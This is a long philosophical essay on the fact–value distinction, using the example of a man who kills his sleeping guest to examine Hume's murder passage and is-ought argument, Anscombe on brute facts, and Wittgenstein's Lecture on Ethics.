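# Whether a purely factual description of behaviour can express value

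## The question and the terms it needs

The fact–value distinction separates statements about how things are from statements about what is good or bad, or about what people ought to do. It belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral judgements are and what, if anything, makes them true. Two of the best-known passages on the subject use a murder as their example. The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that anyone who examines a wilful murder will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but not the vice. Ludwig Wittgenstein (1965), in *Lecture on Ethics*, imagined a book that recorded every fact in the world, and held that its account of a murder would contain no ethical proposition. Whether they were right depends on what counts as a description and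 what it means for one to contain a value.

### One killing, five records

Suppose a man owes money to an old friend. He invites the friend to stay the night and stabs him in his sleep. An observer could record this at five levels, in a richer vocabulary each time:

1. Bodily movements. A hand closes on a knife, an arm comes down, the blade enters another body, and a few minutes later that body's heart stops.
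2. Intentions and beliefs. The man meant to kill. He believed that his friend was asleep and suspected nothing, and he wanted never to repay the loan.
3. Institutional facts. The dead man was the killer's guest and his creditor.
4. A thick word, that is, one that describes and evaluates at once. The killing was treacherous.
5. A verdict. The killing was wrong.

Almost everyone will agree that the verdict evaluates the killing and that the record of movements does not. It is less clear where value enters between the two. It is hard to see how anyone could sincerely call the killing treacherous without holding something against it, which counts against the view that only "wrong" expresses value and everything before it is evidence. "Guest" is not obviously value-free either, since a host has duties towards a guest.

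There is also a case for looking for value in intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* recounts that the philosopher distinguished murder from other killing by what the killer chooses. In her view, choosing the death of an innocent person as a means to an end is always murder. A doctor who gives a dying patient a drug for terrible pain, knowing that it will kill the patient, may or may not be a murderer, depending on the details. The doctor's hand movements could be identical to a poisoner's.

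Anscombe (1958), in *On Brute Facts*, also explained how levels like these are related. In her example, a grocer carts a quarter of potatoes to her house and leaves them there. She calls these facts "brute" relative to the fact that he supplied her with potatoes, because ordinarily nothing more has to happen for him to have supplied her. That he supplied her is in turn brute relative to the fact that she owes him money. Yet the lower description does not entail the higher one. The delivery might have been a scene in an amateur film, or the grocer might have arranged for someone else to take the potatoes away soon afterwards. No one could list all such exceptions in advance, because for every special context one can imagine a further context that changes how we understand it.

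The higher descriptions also need a background of institutions or practices. Nobody can owe a grocer money where there is no buying and selling, although "I owe the grocer" does not describe that institution. In the case of the killing, the invitation and the bed for the night are brute relative to the fact that the dead man was a guest, and nobody can be a guest without some practice of hospitality. The five levels are not fully separate, since the man wanted never to repay a loan, and he could not have wanted that in a society without lending.

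Anscombe then considers a dilemma in which "I owe the grocer" either says only that certain facts of delivery hold or adds something non-factual to them. She replies that the same dilemma would arise for "the grocer supplied me with potatoes", where nobody is tempted by either answer. *Anscombe on Brute Facts and Human Affairs* (Wiseman 2020) describes the relation as part of her wider attempt to reorient the philosophy of action, which she thought had to come before moral philosophy. But the 1958 paper applies it only to debts and potatoes. This leaves open whether "treacherous" stands to "killed his guest" as "owes" stands to "supplied", and whether "wrong" stands in that relation to anything. If they do, a verdict is one more description added to the others, but if not, there is a break somewhere between the movements and the verdict that has to be located.

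### Describing and evaluating

To make a descriptive statement is to say how things are without saying that they are good, bad, right or wrong, as in "the man stabbed his guest". An evaluative statement is a claim that something is good or bad, better or worse, overall or in some respect, such as "the killing was a terrible thing" or "it was a good knife". A normative statement is a claim about what somebody ought to do or has reason to do, such as "he ought to have repaid the loan".

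Evaluative and normative statements usually go together, but one can be true without the other. If the guest had died in an earthquake, his death would still have been bad, but there might have been nothing that anyone ought to have done differently. An argument that no "ought" follows from the facts therefore does not show, without a further step, that no "bad" follows from them. It is easy to overlook this step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* introduces the rule against deriving an "ought" from an "is" and, in the next sentence, extends it to evaluative conclusions in general.

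Reports of evaluations are descriptive. "The neighbours thought the killing wicked" contains an evaluative word, but it is a statement about the neighbours, and it would be true even if they were mistaken. A complete description, such as the book Wittgenstein imagined, would record every fact, including every state of mind. It would therefore report other people's horror at the killing, and perhaps the killer's own guilt. The dispute is about whether anything in it would itself be an evaluation of the killing, rather than a report that people evaluated it.

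### State, entail, fix, convey

A description can relate to a value in at least four ways, and most of the confusion in this area comes from failing to distinguish them.

It *states* the value if one of its sentences affirms the value outright: "he stabbed his guest, which was wrong". It *entails* the value if nobody could accept the description and deny the value without contradiction. "Everything he did that night was wrong, and he killed his guest that night" never calls the killing wrong in so many words, but it follows that it was. (That example has an evaluative premise. The contested case is a description with none.)

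A description *fixes* a value if it leaves no room for the value to differ. If any killing exactly like a given one, including in the killer's thoughts, must be equally wrong, then a full description of that killing fixes its wrongness. A description *conveys* a value if it leads a reader to it, as "he waited until his guest's breathing slowed, and then went to fetch the knife" leads a reader to see the act as wrong.

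One fact can fix another without entailing it, and the usual model for this comes from chemistry. Water is H2O, and nothing could be one without being the other, but chemists had to discover this. So the fact that a glass holds H2O fixes that it holds water, but nobody could deduce the second fact from the first using only logic and the meanings of the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts raises the possibility that evaluative words relate to descriptive ones in the same way. If they do, a complete description would fix that the killing was wrong, but no reader could deduce this from the description alone.

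A description entails whatever it states, and it fixes whatever it entails, since no possible situation makes a contradiction true. Neither relation holds in reverse. Conveying is independent of all three. A prosecutor who picks the right true details can lead a jury to condemn a man who did nothing wrong. Conversely, if the complete description of the killing were rewritten in a code of bare numbers, the facts would still fix the wrongness if they did before, but hardly any reader would be led to condemn anybody.

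So someone can answer "yes" to one question and "no" to another, and actual positions are mixed in this way. In the passage on the murder, Wittgenstein denies that the book would state or entail an ethical judgement, but grants that reading it might cause "pain or rage". He does not say there whether the facts fix the value.

"Treacherous" is harder to classify. Some philosophers think the evaluation is part of such a word's meaning, so that calling the killing treacherous states, or at least entails, that it was bad in a certain way. Others think the meaning is descriptive and a convention of the language attaches the evaluation to it. A third view is that people merely tend to use the word when they disapprove, in which case they only convey the evaluation.

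### Cognitivists, non-cognitivists, naturalists, non-naturalists

Cognitivists hold that a person who calls the killing wrong expresses a belief that can be true or false. Van Roojen points out in *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* that a cognitivist need not believe in moral facts, because error theorists are cognitivists who think all moral statements are false. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) compares error theory to atheism, because atheists think that talk about God purports to refer to something that does not exist.

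Non-cognitivists deny that moral statements are true or false in any substantial sense. On their view, someone who calls a killing wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than ascribing a property to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains the difference between such attitudes and beliefs by their "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to come to match a desire.

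Naturalists are cognitivists who think there are moral facts and that these are natural facts, of the same general kind that science and ordinary observation deal with. Some claim that "wrong" means the same as some descriptive phrase. Others claim only that wrongness is identical with some natural property, and that people have to discover which one, as they discovered that water is H2O.

Non-naturalists believe that there are moral facts and that these are not natural facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* distinguishes this claim about properties from a claim about words, which is that moral predicates have no analysis in non-normative terms. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher associated with the view, accepted both claims.

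The four terms overlap. Everyone who believes in moral facts is a cognitivist, and is either a naturalist or a non-naturalist. The terms are useful because philosophers can give the same answer about the killing for incompatible reasons. Suppose a non-cognitivist, a non-naturalist and a naturalist of the water-and-H2O kind all agree that a complete description in descriptive words would not state that the killing was wrong. The non-cognitivist thinks nothing is missing from the description, because "wrong" does not name a fact. The non-naturalist thinks the description omits a fact, while the naturalist thinks it already includes that fact under another name.

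### What counts as purely descriptive

All of this assumes that people can tell descriptive words from the rest, but it is hard to say how. Saying that descriptive words express beliefs and evaluative words express attitudes presupposes non-cognitivism. A cognitivist thinks that "wrong" and "nocturnal" both express beliefs about the killing. Anyone who believes in moral facts will object that equating the descriptive with the factual rules those facts out from the start. The objection also applies to the idea of a complete description, since a record of every fact would include the wrongness of the killing if wrongness is a fact.

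The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts falls back on a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Jackson, which is to list the terms that people would generally put on the "is" side of the line between "is" and "ought", and count all others as evaluative. The entry's examples of descriptive terms include "square", "gold", "wombat", "beer" and, with the qualifier "plausibly", "painful". "Honest" could be counted either way. The list is probably good enough for most purposes, but it records how people already sort words and gives no basis for deciding the cases where they disagree, which are the ones that cause difficulty. It is unclear, for example, whether "guest" belongs on the list.

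There is some reason to think that a description can be rich without being evaluative. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used "thick description" for an account of what people do that includes their intentions and purposes, not just their bodily motion. Such a description need not evaluate anything. Thick words are a different matter, despite the similar name. On this view, an observer can go from the movements to the intentions, and perhaps to the guest and the loan, using purely descriptive language.

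Other philosophers doubt that the evaluative part of a word like "treacherous" can be separated from the descriptive part. If the two form a single meaning, removing the evaluation does not leave a neutral description. The same doubt may apply to much of the vocabulary for states of mind. An observer who writes that the man repaid trust with spite is describing his psychology, and may well be criticising him too. Anscombe's remark that every description presupposes a context of normal procedure adds to the difficulty, at least if "normal" means "proper" as well as "usual".

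A vocabulary of positions and velocities is about as safe as any from the charge of hidden evaluation, but an observer limited to it could not say that one man killed another on purpose. The words needed to say that are the ones whose neutrality people contest. If no vocabulary is both neutral and adequate to behaviour, then "can a purely factual description of behaviour express value?" asks about something that does not exist, and it needs restating. One restatement asks, for each of the five records, whether a description that uses only the words of that level states, entails, fixes or conveys that the killing was wrong. This can be answered without first proving that any of the five vocabularies is pure, and the answer for "his hand closed on a knife" may well differ from the answer for "he killed his guest".

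## Hume on wilful murder and on "is" and "ought"

Hume's list of what an observer finds in a wilful murder ("passions, motives, volitions and thoughts") stops at the second of the five records of the stabbing, the one that adds intentions and beliefs. It includes nothing like the guest or the loan. In a footnote in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he asks whether property, right or obligation is even "intelligible, without an antecedent morality", which suggests that he would not have thought facts about guests or loans morally neutral.

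In the *Treatise*, the murder passage and the paragraph on "is" and "ought" that follows it come at the end of a long argument against the moral rationalists, who held that reason alone can discover right and wrong. The two are often quoted without that argument. Millgram (1997), in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)*, assumes that the "is" and "ought" paragraph is closely connected to the arguments before it. It seems safer to read the murder passage that way too.

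### What reason can discover

Hume opens by asking whether people use ideas or impressions to tell virtue from vice. Chamberlain explains in *Hume's emotivist theory of moral judgements* that impressions are roughly sense perceptions and feelings, and ideas are the fainter copies of them that people use in thinking. A rationalist has to answer that people tell virtue from vice using ideas.

Hume's first objection is that moral opinions move people to act. People do things because they think themselves obliged, and hold back because they think an act unjust. In his view, reason alone never moves anyone. A man can learn through reason that something he would enjoy exists, or how to get it, but the impulse has to come from a passion. Hume concludes that moral opinions cannot come from reason alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, the argument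 seems to need the premise that moral opinions move people without help from any further passion, and Hume does not defend it. Elsewhere in the *Treatise* he also appears to say that beliefs about future pleasure or pain do produce motives.

His other objection is that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and only something that represents the world, or the relations between ideas, can be true or false. The killer's belief that his guest is asleep represents the world, but the stabbing and the wish to be rid of the debt do not. Passions and actions are "original facts and realities", complete in themselves, so they cannot conform to reason or be contrary to it. They can still be blameable, so being blameable is not the same as being unreasonable.

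A rationalist might look for the falsehood in the beliefs that lead to an action. Hume replies that a man may mistake a nasty fruit for a delicious one and then go the wrong way about reaching it, but nobody thinks him wicked for these errors. The falsehood might instead lie in the beliefs that an action causes in other people, a theory Hume attributes to an unnamed "late author", usually taken to be William Wollaston. Someone who looked through a window and saw Hume with his neighbour's wife might suppose that she was Hume's own. On this theory, Hume says, he would have done nothing wrong if he had shut the windows, because nobody would have been misled.

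For Hume, the understanding only compares ideas and infers matters of fact, so if it could discover vice unaided, vice would have to be either a relation or a matter of fact.

### The sapling and the animals

Hume first considers whether vice could consist in relations. He recognises four that reason can demonstrate: resemblance, contrariety, degrees in a quality, and proportions in quantity or number. All of them can hold between stones as easily as between people, so if vice consisted in them, stones could be vicious. Any further relation proposed must hold only between a mind's inner acts and outer objects, since otherwise a person could be guilty without any connection to the world, or one lifeless object could be guilty towards another. Whoever proposes it must also prove that it would move every well-disposed mind that knew of it. Hume thinks nobody could prove this, because we learn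 what causes what only from experience.

He then offers two cases in which, he claims, the relations are the same but the vice is missing. In the first, an oak drops a seed, and the sapling eventually grows taller than the parent tree and destroys it. The sapling destroys what caused it to exist, as a child does in murdering a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. The obvious objection is that the sapling did not choose to do this. Hume answers that the will is only the cause of the parricide, just as the laws of matter and motion are the cause of the oak's death, and that a different cause does not produce a different relation.

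Hume's sapling argument is too quick. A murderer knows whom he is killing and means to do it, and no sapling could stand in those relations to an oak. They run from an inner act to an outer object, as Hume's first condition seems to require. Hume concludes that it is impossible to show a relation that meets this condition, but the reason he gives is that such a relation "seems difficult to imagine". Anscombe's doctor and the poisoner differ in just such relations. The sapling example does show that a record of bodies and what happens to them doesn't entail guilt, but it is much weaker evidence about a record that includes intentions.

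Hume considers his other case closer to human wrongdoing, since animals have sense, appetite and will. He says that incest between animals involves the same action and the same relations as incest between people, yet has "not the smallest moral turpitude". A rationalist might reply that animals lack the reason to see that it is wrong, which Hume calls circular. Reason can perceive a wrong only if the wrong is already there, so the animals' incest would be wrong even if they failed to notice.

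Hume thought this argument "entirely decisive", but a rationalist can answer it. The ability to understand what one is doing might be part of what makes an act wrong, rather than a means of finding out that it is wrong. Similarly, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false, and that condition is not circular. The rationalist can then say that people and animals differ in a relevant fact. Neither case counts against the view that the facts *fix* a value. To show that they do not, Hume would need two situations that were alike in every fact but different in value, and a wood and a family differ in some of their facts.

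### The murder and its observer

Hume uses the example of wilful murder when he turns to matters of fact. An observer who examines the murder "in all lights" cannot find the vice until he looks within himself and finds a sentiment of disapproval, which Hume says "lies in yourself, not in the object."

Hume's evidence for this is that he looks for the vice and doesn't find it, but he could have missed it because it goes by another name. A naturalist who thinks vice is identical to some natural property, as water is to H2O, could say that an observer who finds the killer's indifference to his friend's life has found the vice without recognising it. The list of motives also looks less neutral if it includes spite. The passage supports the more limited claim that a neutrally worded record of what the killer wanted, felt and thought does not *state* that he was vicious.

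Hume then compares vice with sounds, colours, heat and cold, which "modern philosophy" had placed in the mind and not in objects. Qu, in *Laying Down Hume's Law*, reports Nicholas Sturgeon's suggestion that Hume's model is John Locke's account of colour. Locke held that nobody could infer an object's colour from properties such as the size and shape of its parts, even with full knowledge of those properties. On this model, the killer's psychology might still determine how people will respond to the killing, even though nobody could infer the response from the psychology.

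The description so far has left out the observer. A complete description would include him, or a neighbour who hears of the stabbing and disapproves, because Hume calls the disapproval "a matter of fact". Whether the description then also includes the vice depends on what the neighbour is doing when she says "that was vicious".

The neighbour may be reporting her own feeling when she calls the killing vicious. Hume says that when you pronounce an action vicious, you mean "nothing, but that from the constitution of your nature you have a ..." of blame when contemplating it. If so, the book contains everything she said, and it would be a contradiction to accept the entry about her feelings but deny her verdict. Hume's later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) also suggests this reading. Pigden's *Hume on Is and Ought* quotes a passage from it in which Hume says his theory "defines"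 virtue as whatever mental quality gives a spectator the sentiment of approbation. Even then, the vice would be in the part of the book about the neighbour, and an account of only the killer and his victim would leave it out.

Taken literally, this reading implies that an accomplice who felt no blame would speak truly in saying that the killing was not vicious, and that he and the neighbour would not be disagreeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes versions that avoid this problem. In one, a verdict describes what a spectator would feel from a "common point of view", setting aside her own interests and sympathising with the people who deal with the person she is judging. In another, which J. L. Mackie proposed, a verdict attributes to an action or trait the power to arouse disapproval in a suitable spectator. A killing nobody heard about could then be vicious, and the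 book could contain its vice if it recorded what spectators would feel as well as what they did feel.

Alternatively, the neighbour may be expressing her disapproval. Chamberlain's main textual evidence for this reading comes from the next section of the *Treatise*, where Hume writes that "the very feeling constitutes our praise or admiration" and that "we do not infer a character to be virtuous, because it pleases". If judging a killing vicious is disapproving of it, then the sentence "the neighbour disapproved" describes a judgement without making one. A reader who felt nothing could accept every word in the book without judging the killing. Hume's claim that passions are neither true nor false fits this reading, since a record of truths can include a feeling only by reporting it.

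Chamberlain also finds an argument for the expressive reading in Hume's theory of mind. According to Hume, thinking of a harmful character trait immediately produces disapproval. A moral belief could only be a fainter copy of that feeling, and nobody can have the copy in mind while the feeling itself is present, so the belief cannot form. People mistake moral feelings for beliefs because the feelings are usually calm.

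Rachel Cohon and Don Garrett disagree with the expressive reading of Hume. Cohon thinks that people acquire moral beliefs by copying their moral feelings, much as they acquire beliefs about colour from seeing coloured things. Garrett's example is a person who infers from the *New York Times* that Mother Teresa is virtuous. This reader can plausibly draw the conclusion without first feeling approval. Chamberlain replies to Cohon that a vivid copy of a feeling is a memory rather than a belief, because beliefs in Hume's system come only from causal reasoning. The more familiar argument for the expressive reading starts from the claim that moral judgements are not products of reason alone. According to the Stanford entry, such judgements may still be beliefs, because Hume thinks that some ordinary beliefs arise directly from the senses.

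Hume's remarks about meaning therefore favour the reporting view, while his remarks about the act of judging favour the expressive one. Chamberlain concedes that Hume never unambiguously states emotivism, the view that moral judgements purely express emotion. Some commentators think Hume wanted to explain what causes moral judgements and had no considered theory of what they mean. That would explain the mixed evidence better than either reading does.

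### From "is" to "ought"

In the next paragraph, Hume says that in every system of morality he had met with, the author reasons in the ordinary way for a while, proving that God exists or making observations about human affairs. Then suddenly every proposition contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume asks for an explanation of how the new relation these words express can be deduced from others that are "entirely different from it", which he says "seems altogether inconceivable". Most commentators take "ought" here to cover moral evaluations in general.

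Someone can accept either this claim or the one about the murder without accepting the other. A non-naturalist who thinks that the vice is in the killing itself can agree that no "ought" follows from an "is". Someone who thinks that "vicious" reports disapproval can agree that there is no vice in the killing considered by itself, and still deduce the vice from facts about observers.

On the dominant twentieth-century reading, Hume holds that no set of purely descriptive premises entails a normative conclusion. Philosophers call this thesis Hume's Law, and some have since proved versions of it. Pigden explains well why Hume would have wanted it. Rationalists such as Locke hoped to demonstrate moral truths as mathematicians demonstrate theorems. A demonstrable moral truth must be self-evident or follow from self-evident truths. By the is-ought paragraph, Hume believes he has ruled out self-evident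 moral truths, and there he rules out deriving moral truths from self-evident truths of some other kind. Colin Drummond, his logic professor at Edinburgh, had taught that the conclusion of a valid syllogism contains no matter absent from its premises, and Hume could rely on this principle.

Qu thinks Hume made the stronger claim that no legitimate argument of any kind leads from "is" alone to "ought". "Deduction" usually meant "argument" in the eighteenth century, and Hume himself writes of "deducing general maxims from a comparison of particular instances", which is induction. Hume also concludes in the paragraph that reason does not perceive the distinction between vice and virtue. Since he counts probable reasoning as reason, a gap in strict logic alone would not establish this. Qu's case on the wording is strong, but the argument he reconstructs is less secure because it rests on the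 premise that the two relations are "entirely different", which Hume asserts there without defending.

Other interpreters read the passage as a demand for explanation. Hume writes that a deduction "seems" inconceivable and that "a reason should be given" for it, but he does not say that nobody could give one. On this view, he is criticising rationalists for skipping a step that he can supply by appealing to sentiment and they cannot supply at all. Qu replies that Hume issues a very similar challenge about induction, where he plainly thinks there is no answer. Hume also says that attention to the point would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality", which merely asking for a missing argument would not do.

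The best evidence for the demand reading is that Hume seems to move from "is" to "ought" himself. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in 1959 that Hume passes from facts about human needs and sentiments to moral conclusions. In the *Enquiry*, for example, Hume declares that celibacy, fasting, penance and the other "monkish virtues" are vices, because they are detrimental and disagreeable to those who have them and to other people. Some defenders of Hume's Law reply that he is only explaining how people come to make such judgements. That is hard to believe of this passage, because many people regarded these traits as virtues and Hume was telling them they were wrong.

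Qu replies that the argument has an unstated moral premise, namely that all qualities detrimental and disagreeable in this way are vices. MacIntyre had anticipated this reply and objected that such a premise would be a "compressed definition" and not a moral principle. Qu points out that Hume treats the matter as a question of fact, which he investigates by observing which qualities people praise and blame. But if Hume reached the premise by observation, he seems to have inferred it from an "is". Qu answers that this inference assumes that people generally get morality right, which is another moral claim, and he accepts that the series must end in some moral claim that nothing else supports.

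Pigden reconciles the texts differently. He agrees that Hume gets from feelings to duties, but thinks Hume does it by definition. Hume says that people have an obligation to do something if neglecting it would displease them in a certain manner. Breaking promises displeases them in that manner, so they ought to keep their promises. This inference relies on the meaning of "obligation", just as inferring from "Fritz is a bachelor" that Fritz has no wife relies on the meaning of "bachelor", so it does not violate a law about logic alone. Pigden's Hume believes that a description of human feelings can entail a moral conclusion, in the sense of "entail" that includes the meanings of words.

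That route is available only if moral words report feelings. If the neighbour's verdict expresses her disapproval rather than reports it, no description of her state of mind entails the verdict, because a feeling does not follow from premises. Much of the dispute about "ought" therefore depends on how one reads Hume's passage on murder.

Pigden himself thinks the definitions are false. He argues that informed people who took the general point of view could conceivably approve of something that was not a virtue. If all such spectators came to approve of stabbing one's creditors in their sleep, someone who still called it vicious might be mistaken but would not be contradicting himself, as he would be if Hume's definition gave the meaning of "vicious".

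## Wittgenstein's book of all the facts

In a lecture to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, on 17 November 1929, Wittgenstein held that a book could record every feeling anyone ever had about a murder and still contain no ethics. He was rejecting the view, which Hume sometimes suggests, that moral words report feelings, since on that view such a record would contain the murder's vice. Lavazza (2025), in *Why to Read Wittgenstein’s Lecture on Ethics*, explains that Wittgenstein had just returned to Cambridge, convinced that no reader of his *Tractatus* had understood it, and used the invitation to correct the worst mistakes. The lecture therefore relies on an older theory of language, although he never mentions it to his audience.

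### The chair, the road and the lie

Wittgenstein starts from Moore's definition of ethics as the general enquiry into what is good, and widens it. He says ethics could equally be defined as the enquiry into what is valuable, what is really important, what makes life worth living, or the right way of living. He compares this list to Francis Galton's composite photographs, made by exposing several faces on one plate to bring out their common features. One feature these expressions share is that people use each of them in two senses.

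In the relative sense, a good chair serves a purpose already fixed. A good pianist can play pieces of a certain difficulty with a certain dexterity. It is important not to catch a cold because a cold causes "certain describable disturbances" in one's life. Wittgenstein says that all such judgements are statements of fact, and that we can reword them so that they no longer look like judgements of value. For example, the right way to Grantchester is the way to go if you want to get there in the shortest time.

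Wittgenstein introduces the absolute sense with two imagined conversations. In the first, someone watches him play tennis and remarks that he plays badly. If Wittgenstein answers that he knows but doesn't want to play any better, the other man can only say "Ah then that's all right." In the second, Wittgenstein has told a preposterous lie, and someone says that he is behaving like a beast. If Wittgenstein answers that he knows but doesn't want to behave any better, the critic will say "Well, you ought to want to behave better."

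Wittgenstein concludes that every judgement of relative value is a statement of fact, but that no statement of fact can "be, or imply, a judgment of absolute value".

### What goes into the book

Wittgenstein imagines a book written by someone who knows every movement of every body and every state of mind of every human being who ever lived. The book would contain relative judgements, such as that the killer's knife was a good one for the purpose, and, he adds, "all true propositions that can be made". A non-naturalist will agree that a record of movements and states of mind leaves out the wrongness of the killing. But she thinks "the killing was wrong" is a true proposition, so she will expect to find it in a book of all true propositions. Wittgenstein can exclude it only if it isn't a proposition at all, and the book illustrates that view without giving any evidence for it.

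Wittgenstein also says that the murder would be "on exactly the same level" as any other event, such as a stone falling. *If there is any value that does have value*, a chapter in a 2009 collection on Wittgenstein, disputes this, arguing that "murder" is not a neutral description because it already means an unlawful killing, and that details of motive and intention allow a reader to assess guilt. A murderer who compared his act to a falling stone in court "would be laughed to scorn". Wittgenstein's imagined book might also relate that the murderer suffered remorse and came to see that he should never have done it.

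The objection about the word "murder" is easy to answer, because the author could write "killed his sleeping guest" or something even more neutral. The remorse is also compatible with Wittgenstein's view, since a report that a man condemns his own act describes the man. The point about guilt is harder to answer. "On the same level" could mean that no sentence in the book ranks one event above another, which is true of any book without evaluations. It could also mean that the events do not differ in any way that matters morally. The book does not support that reading, since it records an intention to kill in one case and no intention in the other.

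Wittgenstein expects his audience to think of Hamlet's remark that nothing is good or bad "but thinking makes it so". He rejects it because it seems to imply that good and bad are attributes of our states of mind. He holds that a state of mind, so far as it is a fact that we can describe, is "in no ethical sense good or bad". He therefore disagrees with Hume if Hume thought that moral words report feelings. On that reading, the book records the vice when it records that the neighbour disapproves of the stabbing. For Wittgenstein, her disapproval is a fact like the wound, and neither is ethically good or bad. If Hume instead thought that a moral judgement expresses a feeling, he and Wittgenstein agree that the book contains no moral judgements.

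Wittgenstein applied this view to preferences and feelings in a conversation in December 1930, which Friedrich Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle, recorded in *Notes on Talks with Wittgenstein* (Waismann, 1965). Wittgenstein supposed that someone always preferred the greener of two pictures. Describing that preference would not amount to describing the greener picture as more valuable. He also held that the fact that people prefer something has no value in itself, and that Beethoven's feelings while composing a sonata "were no more valuable than any other feelings".

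### The absolutely right road

Wittgenstein's lecture contains two different arguments that no fact has absolute value, but doesn't distinguish them. One concerns what could bind everybody. Wittgenstein suggests that the absolutely right road would be the one that everybody, on seeing it, would "with logical necessity" have to take or be ashamed of not taking. The absolute good would be a state of affairs that everybody, whatever their tastes, would necessarily bring about or feel guilty for not bringing about. He calls such a state of affairs a "chimera", because none has "the coercive power of an absolute judge".

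As a claim about what people would do and feel, this is surely right. The liar in Wittgenstein's own example knows what he did and feels no shame. But the example counts against using shame as the test of absolute value. The liar evidently does not want to behave better, which is why the critic tells him that he ought to want to. The judgement is absolute in that the liar's indifference does not excuse him, and it could hardly depend on his feeling guilty.

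Requiring logical necessity also makes the conclusion too easy to reach. De Mesel (2023), in *Ethics in the Tractatus*, points out that the early Wittgenstein recognised only logical necessity, and denied that one event ever has to happen because another has. If he was right, no fact of any kind could compel anyone to walk down a road, so moral facts are no different from other facts in this respect.

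Perhaps "have to" means that everybody ought to take the road, whether or not they would. On that reading the claim is much more interesting, and moral realists deny it. Wittgenstein introduces it with "I want to say" and does not argue for it. He does have a fair challenge for realists, who must explain how a fact could give a reason to someone when it bears on nothing they want.

### The teacup and the *Tractatus*

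Wittgenstein's other argument is that words express only facts, just as a teacup holds only a teacupful even if one pours a gallon over it. He supports this with two experiences that seem to him to have absolute value: wonder at the existence of the world and a feeling of being absolutely safe, whatever happens.

He thinks that both descriptions misuse words. It makes sense to wonder at the size of a dog, because one can imagine a dog of ordinary size. Nobody can imagine the world not existing, so it makes no sense to wonder at its existence. Similarly, to be safe is to be safe from something, as when someone indoors is safe from being run over by a bus. He also denies that these expressions are similes, because a simile must stand for something, and he finds no facts that he could state plainly without the simile.

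Wittgenstein then considers the reply that he has not found the right analysis of these expressions. He answers that he would reject every meaningful description of absolute value "on the ground of its significance". He wanted to use these words to go beyond the world, and so beyond meaningful language.

This is based on Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922), which he finished in 1918. As De Mesel explains, a proposition in the *Tractatus* is a picture of a possible situation. It consists of names, which stand for objects and are combined as those objects are in the situation. The proposition is true if the situation obtains. We can understand "the cat is on the mat" without knowing whether it is true, but we have to look at the world to find out. "The cat is on the mat or it is not on the mat" pictures nothing, because it is true whatever the situation. Logical truths like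 this say nothing, but they show the structure that language and the world share.

The remarks on value, numbered 6.4 to 6.421, apply this theory. All propositions are of equal value. Everything that happens is accidental, and if there is any value "that does have value", it must lie outside everything that happens. There can therefore be no propositions of ethics, and ethics "cannot be put into words". The reasoning seems to run as follows:

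1. A proposition pictures a situation that might not have obtained, so whatever it states is accidental.
2. Absolute value is not accidental. If lying is wrong, it does not merely happen to be wrong.
3. So no proposition states that anything has absolute value.
4. A sentence that is neither a proposition nor a truth of logic is nonsense, so sentences about absolute value are nonsense.

Without the picture theory, we have little reason to accept the first step. Nothing could be water without being H2O, yet chemists stated something worth knowing when they said that water is H2O. If a sentence can be both necessary and informative, "lying is wrong" is not meaningless just because it is necessary.

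The second step is also less clear than it looks. Even if a principle about lying is necessarily true, a judgement about a particular liar is not, since he could have told the truth. Wittgenstein calls his wonder at the existence of the world nonsense because, he says, we cannot imagine the world not existing. But we can easily imagine that the liar did not behave like a beast, so this reason does not apply to the lie, his first example of absolute value.

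Rush Rhees, Wittgenstein's pupil and one of his literary executors, noticed the mismatch between the examples. Rhees (2014), *Niektóre kierunki rozwoju poglądów Wittgensteina na etykę*, the Polish translation of a 1965 essay, observes that "you ought to want to behave better" is a natural remark in the circumstances and does not distort language. According to Rhees, Wittgenstein had by then stopped believing that one general account could cover all propositions, and thought instead of many systems of propositions, each with its own rules, like different systems of measurement. But he still regarded language mainly as description, and he could not have treated an object's value as one more measurement alongside its weight and temperature.

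The argument about binding force does not depend on this theory of language if we drop its demand for logical necessity. It gives some support to the claim that a person can know every fact in the book and remain unmoved. But it shows that the book leaves out the wrongness of the killing only if a wrong act must move everyone who knows about it. The argument about language would show that the wrongness is left out, but few people would now accept the theory it rests on.

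### Does "good runner" reduce to a time?

According to Wittgenstein, calling a man a good runner only states his time over some distance. But a six-minute mile is good for a man of seventy and poor for an Olympic finalist, so someone who knew the runner's exact time would still need to know the standard he was being judged by to tell whether he was any good.

The Granchester example is better in this respect because the rewritten sentence mentions the goal. Wittgenstein's wording still contains "right" and "have to", although "this is the shortest road to Granchester" would avoid both. The equivalent sentence about the runner would be "he runs a mile in less time than his club requires of a good runner". This states a fact, which anyone can accept while thinking the club's standard absurd. A coach who calls him good is usually also applying the standard, and may be recommending him for the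 team. So the rewritten sentence can keep the content of the standard, but not the coach's endorsement of it. The same problem arises when someone rewrites a goal as a test.

Wittgenstein also assumes, without argument, that somebody could write out the standard for every relative judgement in descriptive terms. This is plausible for roads and running times but less so for a good pianist, since two people can play the same difficult piece with equal dexterity and one can still play it much better.

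Rhees observes that the man who replies "that's all right" to the tennis player is himself making a judgement of value, since he isn't reporting anything he saw. Rhees takes Wittgenstein to be stating a rule for the use of such remarks when he says that this is all the man "could" say.

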